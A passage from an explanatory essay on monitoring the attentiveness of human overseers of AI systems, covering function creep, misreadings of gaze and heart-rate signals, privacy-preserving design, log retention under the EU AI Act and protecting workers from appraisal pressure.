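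In Longo's account, this can happen without anyone planning it. The system collects readings to help the operator, and the organisation then has them available when it decides who is fit for a job. Over time, people come to see the operator as the weak link, which makes further automation seem like the natural remedy. The operator may not know which reading caused the swarm to take over, and so can't easily challenge it.

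This prediction is reasoned from a literature review, not based on what has happened to swarm operators. But Uber dismissed drivers whom its cameras had filmed breaking the phone rule, which shows how closely safety monitoring and discipline can be connected. Using a safety camera to enforce a safety rule isn't function creep, but Uber could have used the same footage to rank drivers on anything else it showed.

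### Misreadings and pressure to look attentive

Longo also warns that models trained on neurotypical people may misread others, who could then be supervised more closely or judged unfit for the work. An autistic overseer might scan a screen in an unusual order, and someone with a drooping eyelid could have a high PERCLOS reading while fully awake. Medication can also affect the readings, since beta blockers slow the heart and can raise HRV, while stimulants prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can raise the heart rate and widen the pupils.

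A personal baseline corrects for stable differences between people, but not for a new prescription or a changed dose. The overseer might have to tell a manager about a medical condition to explain a run of false alarms, and that disclosure is itself a harm. No one knows how often such misreadings would occur in an oversight job, and few teams employ enough people with any one condition to measure it.

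People may also try to look attentive instead of checking the AI's output. The European Commission notes that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work. Stress can lower HRV, so the monitoring could distort the signal it relies on. The warnings can also distract people, as one Scantracker user found.

### What design can and can't fix

Processing the data on the overseer's device keeps images and heartbeat data from managers, but the response to a warning may still reveal that the overseer seemed inattentive. If the system sends a command to a second reviewer whenever the overseer seems inattentive, the second reviewer will soon work out what a referral means. Referring some randomly chosen commands as well would make each referral less revealing, but it would give the second reviewer more work.

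Deleting readings immediately protects overseers better than a promise not to misuse them, because a new manager can change a policy but can't recover deleted data. But deletion also destroys evidence that might have cleared an overseer after an accident. If the monitor counts as a high-risk system, Article 26 will require the employer to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The designer should therefore keep raw gaze and heart data out of those logs.

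Employers can most easily give workers control over monitoring where mistakes are reversible. An overseer of a coding agent could turn the gaze check off, see every reading and mark alarms as wrong. A robotaxi operator can't reasonably be allowed to turn the check off, but could still see the readings and take any dispute about them to someone independent of their manager, such as an occupational doctor who keeps medical details confidential.

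Keeping the readings out of performance appraisals takes more than a written policy. The employer can agree with workers' representatives that managers will have no access to the readings, and have an outsider check the access records. Results from seeded errors, which are planted to test overseers, need the same protection. An employer that deletes all the heart-rate data but ranks overseers by the planted errors they miss will still put them under pressure to look good, perhaps by objecting to far too many commands.
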